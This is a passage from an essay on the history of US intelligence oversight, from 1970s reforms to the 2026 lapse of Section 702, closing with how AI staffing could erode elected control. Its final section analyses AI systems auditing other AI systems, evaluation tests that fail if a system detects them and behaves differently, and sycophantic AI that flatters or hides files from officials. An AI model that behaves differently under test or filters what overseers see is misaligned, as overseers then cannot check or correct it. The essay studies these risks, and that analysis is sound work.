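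The guidelines were not the only cause of this decline. It had begun before they took effect in April 1976, because militant protest had faded and the FBI had told its offices in August 1975 to prefer quality to quantity. In August 1976 the bureau adopted stricter rules than Levi's. It also moved some investigations into other programmes, so part of the drop is only relabelling. The auditors said they could not measure how much of the decline was due to the guidelines.

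The figures on preliminary investigations are better evidence that the rules mattered. In the first review, 73 percent of the sampled investigations had run past the 90-day limit, and headquarters did not know about roughly two-thirds of those. In the second, field offices had failed to report only 7 of 58, and five of the seven had closed almost immediately.

Control of the bureau improved more than its results did. Only 10 of the 319 cases in the second sample gave advance warning of violence, helped to solve a related crime or led agents to items apparently intended for such a crime. That is about 3 percent, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly have been from 2 to 6 percent. The auditors admitted that a preventive programme is hard to judge, since its existence may discourage the people it watches. But the bureau had apparently dropped more than nine-tenths of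 its cases with little identifiable loss.

The auditors reached these conclusions without full access to the FBI's files, although Keller thought the law clearly entitled them to it. In both reviews they worked from summaries that FBI agents had written. In the second they could check some summaries against copies of selected documents, with informants' names removed, but they never saw the originals. They had good reason to want the originals, because in 1974 the FBI had given the Justice Department a misleading summary of a COINTELPRO letter.

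Keller also worried that the controls might not last, because no statute required them. By November 1977 the Justice Department unit that advised on the FBI's domestic intelligence work already had no staff. The auditors urged Congress to write the limits into law. Congress considered a charter for the FBI but never passed one, and later attorneys general loosened the guidelines several times. Since 2008 agents have been able to open an "assessment" of a person without any particular factual basis for suspicion.

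### Surveillance without warrants after 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders. FISA made such surveillance a crime unless a statute allowed it. A Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, advised that the president's wartime powers overrode FISA.

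The administration bypassed the surveillance court and, for years, told only its presiding judge. It informed a handful of congressional leaders, under restrictions that left them almost powerless. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. Rockefeller knew roughly what the agency was doing, so the system half worked on the first question about elected control, whether officials can find out what an agency is doing, but failed on the second, whether they can change it.

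Lawyers inside the executive branch were the first to correct the programme. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that it was lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, then gave up part of it when Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request.

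After the disclosure, the administration brought the surveillance under the court in January 2007. The surveillance became legal largely because Congress then changed the law to allow much of it. In 2008 Congress also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

### A court that heard one side

Starting in May 2006, the surveillance court ordered telephone companies to give the NSA call records in bulk. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, including purely domestic ones, for a very large share of Americans. A statute let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that all the call records were relevant because investigators might need to search any of them later, and the court heard no opposing argument.

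The court was better at enforcing its own conditions. In January 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. For about half a year, Judge Reggie Walton made the agency get permission for nearly every search. But the collection continued, and Congress renewed the statute in 2011, when many members did not know how the court interpreted it.

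After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog, found no case in which the phone records collected in bulk had concretely changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never allowed the bulk collection programme. Congress ended it the next month with the USA Freedom Act, which also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers and required the government to publish the court's important opinions. *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions* (Mackey, 2019) says a judge soon "blunted" the duty to publish.

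Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The low rejection rate alone doesn't show how carefully the court reviewed them. Walton replied in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially after the court's staff or judges raised objections. A court like this can probably catch an application that is weak on its face, but it is much less likely to catch one that misstates the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications that judges had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

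### The CIA searches its overseers' computers

The CIA began using torture on terrorism suspects in 2002. It told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its interrogation methods that September, but did not brief the other members until September 2006. In 2009 the committee started a full investigation. The CIA insisted that the Senate's investigators read its documents in a CIA building, on a CIA-run computer network. The agency agreed to stay out of the investigators' part of the network.

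In January 2014 CIA employees searched that part anyway, because they suspected that the investigators had obtained an internal CIA review, which supported many of the committee's criticisms. The agency's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the investigators had committed a crime. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, the draft report named this lawyer more than 1,600 times.

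Feinstein denounced the search on the Senate floor in March, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, publicly denied that the agency had hacked the committee's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that five employees had improperly accessed the investigators' files, and that the accusation against the investigators rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised, but a review board he appointed recommended no punishment, and the Justice Department prosecuted nobody.

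The CIA's agreement to stay out of the Senate Intelligence Committee's files failed because the CIA controlled the computers they were stored on. The agency's statutory inspector general did what the 1989 law intended and contradicted his own director within months, but he could not decide what happened to the people responsible. The committee still published a 500-page summary of its findings in December 2014.

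### Searching for Americans in foreigners' messages

Unlike the original FISA, Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and handling the information collected. Once the court approves the rules, the government can, for up to a year, order companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Those foreigners sometimes write to Americans, and the FBI, CIA and NSA can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant.

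FBI agents broke the rules for these searches on a large scale. They searched for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Supervision inside the bureau had failed, but Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches found many of the violations and reported them to the court, which complained repeatedly but kept approving the programme.

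A software change probably did more than the complaints to reduce the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Until 2021 the FBI's system included that data in an agent's search unless the agent opted out. Afterwards, agents had to opt in. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,000 in 2022, though one batch about foreign hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 figure. In 2024 Congress wrote several of the FBI's new restrictions into law, but the House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212 to 212 tie.

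The count reached about 5,500 in 2024, but it may be a large undercount. In March 2026 the court found problems with "filtering tools". According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), these tools let agencies narrow results without formally searching for a target, and so escape oversight. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) relays a WIRED report that analysts could retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires. The campaign group Demand Progress says the government kept no audit trail, which would make it hard to establish later how many Americans were affected.

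### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. Congress postponed the deadline twice, the second time to 12 June, after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate's refusal frustrated some House Republicans. On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to defeat an extension in a procedural vote (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a shorter extension, and Section 702 expired on 12 June for the first time since 2008.

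Privacy concerns were only part of the reason. That spring President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as temporary head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed.

Very little surveillance stopped, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. Under the 2008 act, existing orders remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court still supervises them, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Courts have tested a similar rule before. When an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it, and the surveillance court made the company comply, according to the Brennan Center.

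The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress passes a new law, they will generally need a court order for each target. Because the programme covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, that would end it in anything like its present form. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme.

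Members of Congress have had to argue about renewal while the court's March opinion stays secret. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but it did not. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, told colleagues in a letter that the opinion described "serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026), and he made a classified account available to senators. The law required publication within 180 days. That deadline passed on 13 September, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. The opinion was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct.

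In November Democrats won both houses, and supporters of Section 702 began trying to renew it before the new members arrive in January. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act quickly because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that Wyden and others would oppose any renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement.

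An expiry date resembles the annual budget votes described earlier, because either house can end a power by refusing to renew it. The court's approvals weaken this check considerably. Because the agencies obtained their approvals in March, the House and Senate would have to keep refusing for nine months after the lapse before their refusal had much effect, and an election could change their membership in that time.

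### Which reforms lasted

All the main reforms still exist in some form. Presidents sign findings, both committees have permanent staff, and no FBI director since Hoover has served longer than Robert Mueller, whom Congress specially allowed 12 years. The public record since 1975 contains nothing quite like COINTELPRO or the Castro plots. The well-known failures also make oversight look worse than it is, because outsiders rarely hear about it when overseers talk a secret agency out of something.

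The weakest reforms are those that the executive branch can undo or ignore alone. Levi's guidelines were the clearest case, and the missed deadline for the court's opinion is the most recent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Trump also dismissed three members of the privacy board that had examined the telephone records, leaving it without a quorum. That year the FBI closed the internal auditing office that had checked its Section 702 searches and gave the work to another division.

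The duty to keep Congress informed is formally stronger, since only a new law can repeal it. But members cannot easily tell when an agency is leaving something out, and Congress has never secured the access to original files that its auditors wanted in 1977. Its best investigation since then, into CIA torture, depended on the CIA's computers.

Reforms have worked better when an agency needs something from an outsider who has a reason to refuse. Telephone and internet companies hold most of the data agencies want, and FISA exposes them to lawsuits if they hand it over unlawfully. Several companies still helped the NSA without court orders after 2001, and the immunity Congress gave them in 2008 left companies with less reason to fear such lawsuits.

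The expiry date gives Congress similar power over the agencies, but only if the executive branch accepts that it needs a statute. On 6 June 2026, six days before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service, they urged him to have the agencies look for other ways to watch the same targets and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

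## Whistleblowers and leakers as a check

A president could keep an executive order like the one Cotton and Grassley suggested secret. Most members of Congress might then learn of it only from someone inside the government, as they did with the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in 2005. Whistleblowers report wrongdoing, sometimes through official channels, while leakers give secrets to people not authorised to have them, for good reasons or bad.

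Before a disclosure can correct anything, someone has to see the wrongdoing, object to it, have evidence, find a channel, and convince people with the power to act. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, only about 17 percent of cases would get through all five.

### The disclosures behind the 1970s investigations

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* that the Army was watching lawful political activity across the country. History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past* puts the operation at more than 1,500 plainclothes agents in 300 offices. Pyle had already left the Army, which made objecting less risky, but finding an outlet was harder. The *New York Times* declined his article, according to Common Dreams (2020), although 41 other newspapers carried it after the magazine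 did.

The Army first denied the story, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*, and nearly talked Congress out of acting on it. The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) complained that "plausible denials and half-assurances" had placated Senator Sam Ervin and a House member when they threatened hearings. The Army first cut back the surveillance in June 1970, when two committees were planning hearings. That December, NBC News reported that the Army had also watched a senator and a congressman, and Ervin read the Senate a letter about the spying. Former agents testified at his hearings in February 1971. The Defense Department imposed controls the next month, 14 months after the story appeared and after several more disclosures.

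FBI agents around the country had worked on COINTELPRO since 1956, but none is known to have exposed it as Pyle had exposed the Army's surveillance. Hoover could dismiss them at will, and the Church Committee thought the agencies' insularity had kept officers from questioning what they were doing.

Outsiders obtained evidence of the FBI's political surveillance. On 8 March 1971 eight activists, led by the physicist William Davidon, broke into the FBI's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. By the burglars' count, 40 percent of the files dealt with political surveillance and 1 percent with organised crime. One memorandum recommended more interviews with dissenters to convince them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox".

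The burglars then mailed copies of the documents anonymously, but two members of Congress gave theirs to the FBI, and most newspapers at first refused to publish them. The *Washington Post* confirmed that the files were authentic and ran a story on 24 March. Hoover ended COINTELPRO a month later, but the public still didn't know what it was. The name appeared on one of the stolen papers, and the NBC reporter Carl Stern had to sue the government to get documents explaining it, which he received in December 1973. The FBI assigned up to 200 agents to the burglary but never solved it.

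Senior members of Congress learned of improper conduct at the CIA but took no visible action. In May 1973 the agency's new director, James Schlesinger, learned that it had dealings with Howard Hunt, one of the organisers of the Watergate break-in, and ordered employees to report anything else that might be improper. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages and became known as the "Family Jewels". Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, described the contents to senior members of the armed services committees, who kept quiet. On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied illegally on the antiwar movement. Within about five weeks President Ford had appointed a commission to investigate and the Senate had created the Church Committee. The members Colby briefed had known much of this for over a year, but they could no longer ignore it once it was public.

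### Mark Felt and Edward Snowden

Mark Felt, the FBI's second-ranking official, secretly guided the *Washington Post* reporter Bob Woodward on the Watergate scandal in 1972 and 1973. He had the bureau's evidence, and Woodward believed him. Felt's motives were mixed. After J. Edgar Hoover's death, President Nixon had passed him over and put an outsider, L. Patrick Gray, in charge of the bureau, and the White House was interfering with the FBI's Watergate investigation. Felt wanted to protect the independence that Hoover had built up. In *Leak* (2012), the journalist Max Holland argues that Felt mainly wanted to ruin Gray and get his job.

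In the same period, Felt approved illegal break-ins at the homes of people connected to the Weather Underground, a militant group. A jury convicted him in 1980, and President Reagan pardoned him. His leaks helped expose a president's abuses, but he was also defending an agency that was itself committing abuses.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents containing evidence that earlier critics had lacked. That February the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702, five votes to four, because the people suing could not show that the government was watching them. In June the *Guardian* published a secret court order for the call records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the order affected it. Its lawsuit led to the 2015 ruling against bulk collection, weeks before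 Congress ended the programme. The disclosures also prompted a complaint that led the European Union's highest court to strike down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done "tremendous damage" to national security. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the evidence is classified. But some of the published documents revealed methods the NSA used to spy on foreign governments, work that Congress funds the agency to do.

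Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia. He says he raised his concerns at work, but the committee found no evidence that he had used the official channels. He has pointed to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who helped a government inquiry into a failed NSA programme and later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010, and the case ended when he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour.

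### The lawful route and who can block it

The law gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to take secrets to Congress. They start by complaining to an inspector general. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law in intelligence work, and disagreements about policy do not count.

Under the process charted in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an employee's complaint appears credible. If it does, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, must send it to the intelligence committees within seven days. If it does not, the employee may still take it to the committees, but needs the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

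This route worked in 2019, with some difficulty. A complaint alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible. The acting director withheld it from the committees, but Atkinson told them it existed, and they received it within weeks. The House impeached Trump, the Senate acquitted him, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

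Few complaints reach Congress. Of the seven that the Intelligence Community Inspector General received between October 2025 and March 2026, none did. Three did not meet the definition of an urgent concern, two came from people the law does not cover, one complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In mid-April 2025 an intelligence employee sent the inspector general's office a one-page complaint, which the employee completed on 21 May. It alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political purposes. The employee's lawyers set out their side in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026).

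According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the NSA intercepted a conversation about a person close to President Trump. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff. He said she also told the NSA to send the details only to her.

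The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided on 4 June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, with new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The employee had asked for Gabbard's security instructions on 6 June, and the inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly. In a letter of 24 February 2026, published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), two senior Democrats said the employee still did not have them.

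*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Warner accused Gabbard's office of trying to "bury" the complaint and said the law required it to reach Congress within 21 days. He seems to overstate the law, since its 14-day and seven-day limits get a complaint to Congress only if the inspector general finds it credible. It is more damaging that the employee could not speak to Congress without instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint.

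Gabbard's office said everything she did was "fully within her legal and statutory authority" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*). Its lawyer pointed out that the law sets no deadline for the instructions. Gabbard said she had first seen the complaint in late January. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide who became inspector general in autumn 2025, said he had discussed it with her in early December. He attributed the delay partly to the classified material, staff changes and a 43-day government shutdown. But the shutdown began in October, almost four months after the employee asked for instructions.

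Fox sent the complaint to eight congressional leaders in February 2026, shortly after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. The newspaper's story may not have been the reason he sent it, because Gabbard had given final approval on 30 January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The leaders saw a heavily redacted copy and could not take notes. When some of them asked for the underlying intelligence report, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which protects some of a president's confidential communications.

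The Republican chairmen of the intelligence committees dismissed the complaint as not credible, while Warner said the redactions made it impossible to judge. Johnson's finding on the first allegation supported the chairmen. But she was never able to assess the second, and Fox said that her office closed the case in June 2025 without investigating further. Fox would not have called the complaint urgent, and lawmakers would then never have received it, according to Newsday. So whether Congress saw the complaint depended on who was inspector general when it arrived.

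Gabbard resigned in May, citing her husband's cancer (Kinnard, Weissert and Klepper 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director*). In June Fox told the House Intelligence Committee that weak oversight of intelligence had become one of the country's most serious security risks. *Statement for the Record* (Fox 2026) reports 52 urgent-concern complaints in five years and "systemic delays" in handling them. While Fox was reviewing one in January 2026, another agency's inspector general told his office that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. Fox had to decide on the fourteenth day without being confident he had the evidence he needed.

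Fox asked for criminal investigators who could compel testimony. He mostly blamed career officers who put their own agency first, and he did not mention the Gabbard complaint, which had stalled in the director's office. Investigators with more power would not have fixed that delay, but a deadline might have, if employees could go to the committees without instructions after it passed.

### Are leaks the main check?

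The Church Committee found that many illegal or abusive domestic operations ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. COINTELPRO and the Army's surveillance both ended this way. But the threat of exposure had to last. In the 1960s the CIA considered suspending its mail opening while a Senate subcommittee investigated invasions of privacy. The chief postal inspector predicted that the inquiry would soon cool off, and the CIA kept opening letters until 1973.

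Officials did stop some abuses themselves. In August 1973 a new tax commissioner closed a unit that was gathering political intelligence. Schlesinger's "Family Jewels" review led the CIA to end or limit several programmes, including CHAOS, before Hersh's article appeared. The committee praised such cases but thought there were too few to justify letting agencies police themselves. Schlesinger said his review came in the wake of Watergate, so fear of exposure probably contributed even to that.

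Leaks more often started a correction than finished one. The Army stopped only after repeated pressure from Congress, and Hersh's article led to an inquiry that uncovered far more than he had reported. A senior NSA official said the agency ended SHAMROCK in May 1975 partly because that inquiry had made exposure more likely. The people who held hearings and demanded files deserve too much of the credit for leaks to count as the main check, though in the 1970s they might not have begun without the leaks.

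The known cases are probably a biased sample, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out. If each person who knows of an abuse has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, an operation with 1,500 people, like the Army's, has a 78 percent chance of exposure each year. One known to 13 people, like the CIA's plot with gangsters to kill Castro, has about a 1.3 percent chance. The true rate must vary widely, since COINTELPRO lasted 15 years without a known leak from inside. But small conspiracies are surely easier to hide, and an agency that replaced most of its staff with AI systems would have fewer potential leakers unless the systems reported wrongdoing themselves.

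Retaliation presumably makes people less willing to come forward. In April 2026 Gabbard's office asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges over the 2019 complaint. The targets included the employee who made it, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) alleges that officials manufactured the case against the president. Sen. Mark Warner's office called the referral apparent retaliation in *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). Whatever the referral's merits, potential whistleblowers now know that using the lawful route can put them at risk of prosecution years later.

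The system for punishing retaliation offers whistleblowers little reassurance. The Intelligence Community Inspector General closed six reprisal cases in the six months to March 2026 and upheld only one, in part. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023. Six cases are too few to show whether most of the claims were weak or whether retaliation is hard to prove when the accused agency holds the records.

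Leakers are also unelected. Felt and Snowden each decided alone what the public should know, and an official who leaks to sabotage a policy is escaping elected control. Whether a leak strengthens or weakens elected control depends partly on whether elected officials already knew what it revealed. Most members of Congress learned from the leaked telephone-records order how the government was using a law they had renewed, and they could then change it. But when Snowden revealed methods of foreign spying that elected officials had knowingly approved, he overrode their decision.

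A whistleblower who goes to the intelligence committees avoids most of this problem, because elected officials then decide what to do with the secret. But if the director blocks access to the committees, the whistleblower has to choose between staying silent and leaking illegally.

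## Sources of autonomy that AI staff would strengthen

Leaks matter because superiors often cannot find out for themselves what officials are doing. AI staffing could make it harder for them to find out, since AI systems can do far more work than human officials, with fewer people who understand it. An agency could therefore escape elected control even if its AI systems followed its orders exactly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people in general can lose control to AI far below superhuman ability, even if no AI system gains control.

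### How much of the work AI does

In April 2026 the White House budget office published an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI at federal agencies in 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, and that the total had more than doubled from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69 percent, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. FedScoop notes that the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it omits many of the agencies with the worst records of escaping control.

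A count of uses is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because a tool that summarises meetings and a system that processes every benefit claim each count once. The individual entries are more informative. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support public services and benefit payments, and 170 at the Justice Department that support law enforcement. Some of the systems at Veterans Affairs help to process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). At the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, nearly 200 AI agents were working autonomously by September (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

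AI therefore seems to do a modest but growing share of government work. None of these figures measures how many decisions AI systems make without a person checking them.

*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) found that as federal agencies' workforces shifted towards occupations more exposed to AI between 2019 and 2024, the share of routine jobs fell. The paper measured exposure by how far AI could in principle do or assist with the tasks in a job, so an agency could score highly without using any AI. Because each occupation's score was fixed, an agency's exposure could change only when its mix of staff did.

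### Superiors who cannot check the work

Suppose an agency's officials make 40,000 decisions a year and its inspectors can review 2,000 of them, or 5 percent. If AI lets the agency make 400,000 decisions a year, the same inspectors can review only 0.5 percent.

The lower inspection rate weakens some audits more than others. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 errors at either rate, and will measure the overall share of errors about equally well. But the inspectors will leave about 3,980 errors uncorrected at the lower rate, compared with 380 at the higher one. They will also be much less likely to find a small number of deliberate abuses. Suppose the agency wrongly rejects 100 applications from people who have criticised it. Inspectors who check 5 percent of decisions have a more than 99 percent chance of picking at least one of those applications,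 but if they check 0.5 percent, the chance is only 39 percent. By the deterrence rule, the penalty for an abuse would then have to be 200 times the gain from it, instead of 20 times.

AI could also do the auditing. A second system would need to review only 18,000 decisions to bring the audit rate back to 5 percent, and it could probably review all 400,000. Suppose it flags 80 percent of the 4,000 wrong decisions and 1 percent of the correct ones. If the inspectors spend half their time on flagged decisions, enough for 1,000 reviews, they will find about 450 errors. They would find about 10 in 1,000 reviews chosen at random.

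Using one AI system to check another works only if the two make different mistakes. If both run on the same model and it misreads a rule about income, the second will probably approve the decisions that the first got wrong. Different models can also make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data, follow the same faulty instructions or work from the same incomplete file. Congress's auditors had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to judge the FBI's cases from summaries that FBI agents had written.

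The inspectors should therefore spend the rest of their time on decisions that the auditing system passed. In those 1,000 reviews, they would find about 2 errors if the system worked as assumed, and about 10 if it had missed every wrong decision.

AI does make one kind of check easier, because an inspector can give a system thousands of invented applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's nationality, and see whether the decisions change. A human official would almost always notice such a test. The check fails if the system can tell the tests from real cases and treats them differently.

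So far, agencies have not documented their checks on AI systems well. They must report extra information about "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk management. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, but its overseers cannot tell whether it did.

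The definition also became narrower. In 2024 the stricter rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. When the test changed to "the principal basis", the rules stopped covering 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first, and a system can significantly influence that choice without being the principal basis for it.

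Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop to check AI had become "untenable" after staff cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring the department's networks continuously. These measures could stop an agent from reaching data it should not see, but they would do little to reveal that it had wrongly refused a farmer's loan. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop and said that people who give a gun to a child are still responsible for the consequences.

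### Control of drafts and of what reaches the decision-maker

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people who could spot a bad draft.

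The person who writes the first draft usually decides much of the final one. Here, political appointees were promoting the plan, which might well have given them more power over career staff. A secretary who no longer has to wait for reluctant experts to write a rule can change policy faster. Zerzan himself said, "We're flooding the zone." Congress and the public would be in a weaker position because they would have to read many more rules.

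AI may also affect which objections to proposed rules reach agency officials. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are developing tools to sort public comments, and that the Treasury has a tool that can pick regulations to rescind and draft the documents. Congress relies on the comment period as one of its fire alarms. If AI wrote the draft and also chose which objections officials read, an error in the model could produce a bad rule and keep officials from seeing the complaints about it.

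In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for precedents in imperial China. In the trap, a ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but real power passes to whoever sorts the papers and drafts the replies.

Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him. Others said it was a deer, and he later had them prosecuted. After that, the emperor could not expect his officials to contradict the chancellor. Niu compares this with sycophancy in AI models, which can learn to agree with a user's mistakes because people rate agreeable answers highly.

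Tang emperors who wanted faster military communications sent documents through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs could influence an emperor's decisions without changing a word of any document, for example by holding back a famine report until he had approved a campaign. A modern official who asks an AI system for the relevant files likewise sees only the ones it ranks highest, and does not know what it left out.

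The Ming case most closely resembles the Transportation Department's plan. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject a reply, but then someone had to write another. Suppose an official receives 200 drafts a week and needs two minutes to approve each one or an hour to replace it. Approving them all takes less than seven hours, while replacing one in ten and approving the rest takes about 26 hours.

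Niu chose these stories to illustrate how a ruler can lose control, so they cannot show how often it happens. The historian recorded the tale of the deer about a century later. Unlike Zhao Gao, who wanted power, an AI system can flatter or omit things without wanting anything.

Niu also tested the idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using the United Nations' index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance that the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, would list any incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. The number of incidents per person did not change noticeably. Niu interprets the lower chance of a recorded incident as a sign that digital administrations absorb failures before the public hears of them.

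This evidence is weak because the main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a second version that is significant depends on only six countries. Niu acknowledges that the public record looks the same whether a government hides its failures or has none. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, which a government's online services are unlikely to conceal.

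Niu finds better support in two scandals. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government system calculated welfare debts automatically, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud. Both countries had highly digital governments, and both took years to correct the harm.

But software was only part of the problem in Australia, because people decided what ministers read. Officials had legal advice that the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention it.

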